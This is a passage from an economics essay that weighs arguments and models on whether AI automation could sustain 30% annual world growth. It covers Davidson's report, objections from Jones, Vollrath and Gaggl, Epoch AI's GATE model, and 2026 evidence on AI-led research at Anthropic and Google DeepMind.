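| 99% | 100 times | 17.6 |

The last column matters because Appendix G of Davidson's report counts growth as explosive only if it stays above 30% for more than ten years. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from 2023, also set a minimum of a decade. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold, which in this example requires machines to do about 93% of tasks. If they do 90%, growth at that rate could last nearly nine years, which would be the fastest in history but too brief to meet Davidson's definition.

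The example is too strict in assuming that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and output there rose in proportion, the limits for 50% and 90% automation would be 4 and 100 instead of 2 and 10. The automated share can also keep rising, so the pace of automation matters as much as whether a bottleneck exists. Once machines are extremely productive, output grows by 30% a year for as long as the human share of tasks shrinks by 23% a year.

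*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking AI's work as the ultimate weak link, arguing that even if AI does 99% of the execution, the 1% that needs human oversight prevents a singularity. Such a bottleneck may rule out infinite output, but in the table a 1% bottleneck still allows more than 17 years of 30% annual growth.

### Ben Jones's objections and Davidson's replies

Jones doubted that automating a task always makes it possible to scale it up. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a million more of them will not get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. People want quicker journeys, which require inventing a much faster vehicle and building the infrastructure for it. He saw similar limits in restaurant meals and in mending broken bones.

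Even if AI did the inventing, research would still need new facts as well as new theories, and experiments take time. An AI system that needed a bigger particle collider to test its ideas would have to wait years for the result, however quickly it could think.

Jones and Davidson also disagreed about the arithmetic. Jones calculated that if AI did half the economy's tasks with infinite productivity, income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson used an elasticity of 2/3, which he understood to be a standard value, and got a fourfold rise. Jones's figure would need an elasticity of about 0.37 in this type of formula. At 30% growth a year, a fourfold rise would take about five years and a 50% rise less than two. Both are shorter than a decade, so Davidson's case depends on what AI does next. He suggested that a fast-growing population of AI systems could move on to whatever people still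 valued, for example by designing robots or finding ways to extend life.

Some of the obstacles were political. Jones expected displaced doctors and lawyers to resist, and he thought governments would be slow to replace their own unionised staff. Davidson answered that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person approved it. Jones replied that this person would be the bottleneck. Davidson's better answer was competition between countries. If one region let AI and robots run its economy, it would grow until others copied it or it dominated world output. This competition makes a permanent political block unlikely, though a delay of decades would still matter to a forecast that ends in 2100.

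Davidson also tried to show that output could grow a great deal without new kinds of goods. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world output per head is about $10,000. Giving everyone that much would take a hundredfold increase in output, and doing it in 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year.

Jones pointed out that this was a different argument, because growth models of AI usually concern the most advanced economies. Poor countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and Davidson had not explained how AI would fix these. Davidson replied that skilled migrants usually earn high salaries even in poor countries, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of skills that AI could supply. Both points seem right. The hundredfold figure shows that human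 wants leave plenty of room for growth, but not that AI could satisfy them in 18 years.

Jones's and Davidson's positions ended up closer than they began. Jones thought sustained growth of 30% a year very unlikely, since a century of it would multiply income about 250 billion times. But he said a limited period, "like a decade", seemed more plausible, and that is roughly what Davidson's definition requires.

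### Output, productivity and what people want

Dietrich Vollrath thought Davidson had confused growth in productivity with growth in output. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of the gain reached wages, pay would double about every seven years, and someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35. Many people would retire by then, or work 15 hours a week. If they cut back on work and investment as fast as productivity rose, GWP wouldn't grow at all. Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth in productivity at perhaps 20%, and of explosive growth in GWP at "like 0% low".

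Davidson replied that if robots did the work, people could take more leisure without reducing output. Vollrath accepted that this was probably right in the end, but asked how many robot servants one family could use. He expected people to spend their gains on things that machines had not made cheap. Although we have become very good at making refrigerators, people don't buy a dozen of them, but spend the money on things like holidays or surgery.

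He had a similar answer to Davidson's argument about the rich. Jeff Bezos invests most of his income rather than buying 60,000 times as many refrigerators as Vollrath, and he probably spends some of the rest on things that are valuable because they take so much labour, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn. If an economy moved towards goods like these, raising productivity would become harder and harder.

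But Vollrath made several concessions that are hard to reconcile with a probability near zero. He agreed that billions of poor people could buy a great deal before demand became a problem. He also accepted that countries competing for power might keep buying more weapons as they got cheaper, and that people will probably always want better health. He wrote that productivity might not reach its ceiling until it was 100 or 1,000 times today's level. A hundredfold rise in output would take more than 17 years at 30% a year. So although his argument is a good reason to expect growth to slow as people get richer, it does less to rule out a decade of very fast growth before then.

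Paul Gaggl was more sympathetic, finding Davidson's assessment "quite reasonable". He thought a few decades of explosive growth conceivable, but doubted that it could last much longer. To estimate when people might run out of things to buy, he took the annual increase in Bill Gates's wealth, $4 billion, as a rough upper limit on one person's yearly consumption. Starting from output of about $23,000 per person, the world would reach that limit in 46 years at 30% growth and in over 600 years at 2%. The limit is generous, because an increase in wealth is not consumption, but even one a hundred times lower would allow nearly 30 years of growth at 30%.

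Gaggl also thought AI might completely replace people in research but not in making physical things. He wrote that this could surely raise growth above 2%, and he saw no particular reason why growth could not exceed 30%. Baumol's effect is one reason it could not, because the need for people would limit how fast new ideas could be turned into products.

In Korinek's two-island scenario, AI takes off without explosive growth in GWP because of what statisticians count as GDP. A new server farm adds to GDP as investment, but the energy and maintenance an AI system uses are mostly intermediate goods, which GDP excludes. Korinek noted that real GDP for humans could even fall if AI systems made energy more expensive.

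Total output can also grow slowly while people's lives improve greatly. Coey (2025) argued that cost disease is compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy and raising living standards a lot. He thought it more useful to ask how much AI will raise productivity in each sector. That is a good way to study AI's effects, but it doesn't help defend a forecast about GWP, which is by definition a total.

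### What later models add

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would matter, how valuable superhuman abilities would be and how quickly automation would proceed. They received funding from Open Philanthropy and comments from Davidson and Korinek, so their review was not fully independent of Davidson's report.

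The research organisation Epoch AI built a model that assigns values to some of these unknowns. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes bottlenecks because it treats human and automated tasks as complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

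Growth in the model rises sharply well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that it may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that investors were uncertain, that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, and that displaced workers never found other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

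These results depend on automation continuing to spread. If it stopped at 30% of tasks, the simple formula above would allow output to rise by only 43%, which is two years of growth at 20%. The results also depend on enormous investment. The model's ideal planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion. The default settings gave world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely.

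In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model for taking bottlenecks seriously but criticised it for treating the relationship between people and AI as fixed. An AI system that helps an experienced worker today might supervise or replace that worker later. People could also take on new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. Golub thought changes like these could alter the main results.

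*GATE* has other gaps that make fast growth easier. It doesn't separate manual from mental work, although AI has made slower progress in the physical world. It also leaves out how people shift their spending between goods, so it can't capture Vollrath's objection. But it also excludes technological progress outside AI, and including it would make growth faster. The model is useful for showing that bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent a boom, but its dates deserve little weight.

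In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Chad Jones and Tonetti (2026) start their model from economic history and get much slower growth. They found that in America since 1950, machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performed. Most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950 while machines kept improving at their actual rate, 87% of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity (the output that measured labour and capital do not account for) would not have happened.

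The figure supports both sides. It shows that better machines add little to growth when they do a fixed set of tasks, as Ben Jones argued. But it also shows that most growth has come from automating new tasks, and Davidson expects AI to speed up that automation. The figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

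They then projected the model forward. If AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the faster case, but forecasts at least 30% by then because automation will happen sooner. The disagreement is therefore more about how quickly AI will remove bottlenecks than about whether they exist. The history of automation since 1950 is a sensible starting point for estimating that speed, but no machine in that history could learn most jobs.

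### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI research is the natural place to look for early signs, because companies that build AI systems can use them immediately. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate Anthropic made in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

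An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is far faster than the automation in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. But this happened at one company whose staff know the technology unusually well and whose work is mostly digital. A similar share also might not speed up research much. If Claude did 26% of research tasks infinitely fast and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only 35% faster under the simple formula.

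Claude has also improved at choosing the next step in research, a task that might otherwise remain a human bottleneck. In an internal experiment at difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is some evidence that research judgement may become automatable, though choosing one step is easier than directing a whole project.

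Estimates differ on how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and argued that five times would be enough. In the simple formula, the 40-fold estimate implies that staff time accounts for about 51% of what research needs, and the fivefold estimate implies about 63%, with computing power and other inputs making up the rest. A modest difference in the share assigned to staff time therefore changes the speedup needed from automation by a factor of eight.

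Google DeepMind's evidence suggests strong bottlenecks. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's article on the finding, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. We would expect this from Baumol's effect if AI speeds up coding but not other work. The evidence is not conclusive, because without AI's help progress might have slowed as ideas became harder to find. In November 2026 The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

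None of these figures measures output in the wider economy. Faster research would strengthen the feedback that Davidson and colleagues modelled in their 2026 paper, but GWP would grow explosively only if the gains spread to most of what people buy.

Measured growth has not accelerated so far. Chad Jones's 2026 essay *AI and Our Economic Future* still describes American growth as stable, even though a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Davidson accepted in 2021 that the lack of acceleration in economic data was a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years. It is much weaker evidence against explosive growth in the second half of the century, because even in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti considered, the explosion comes only around 2060.
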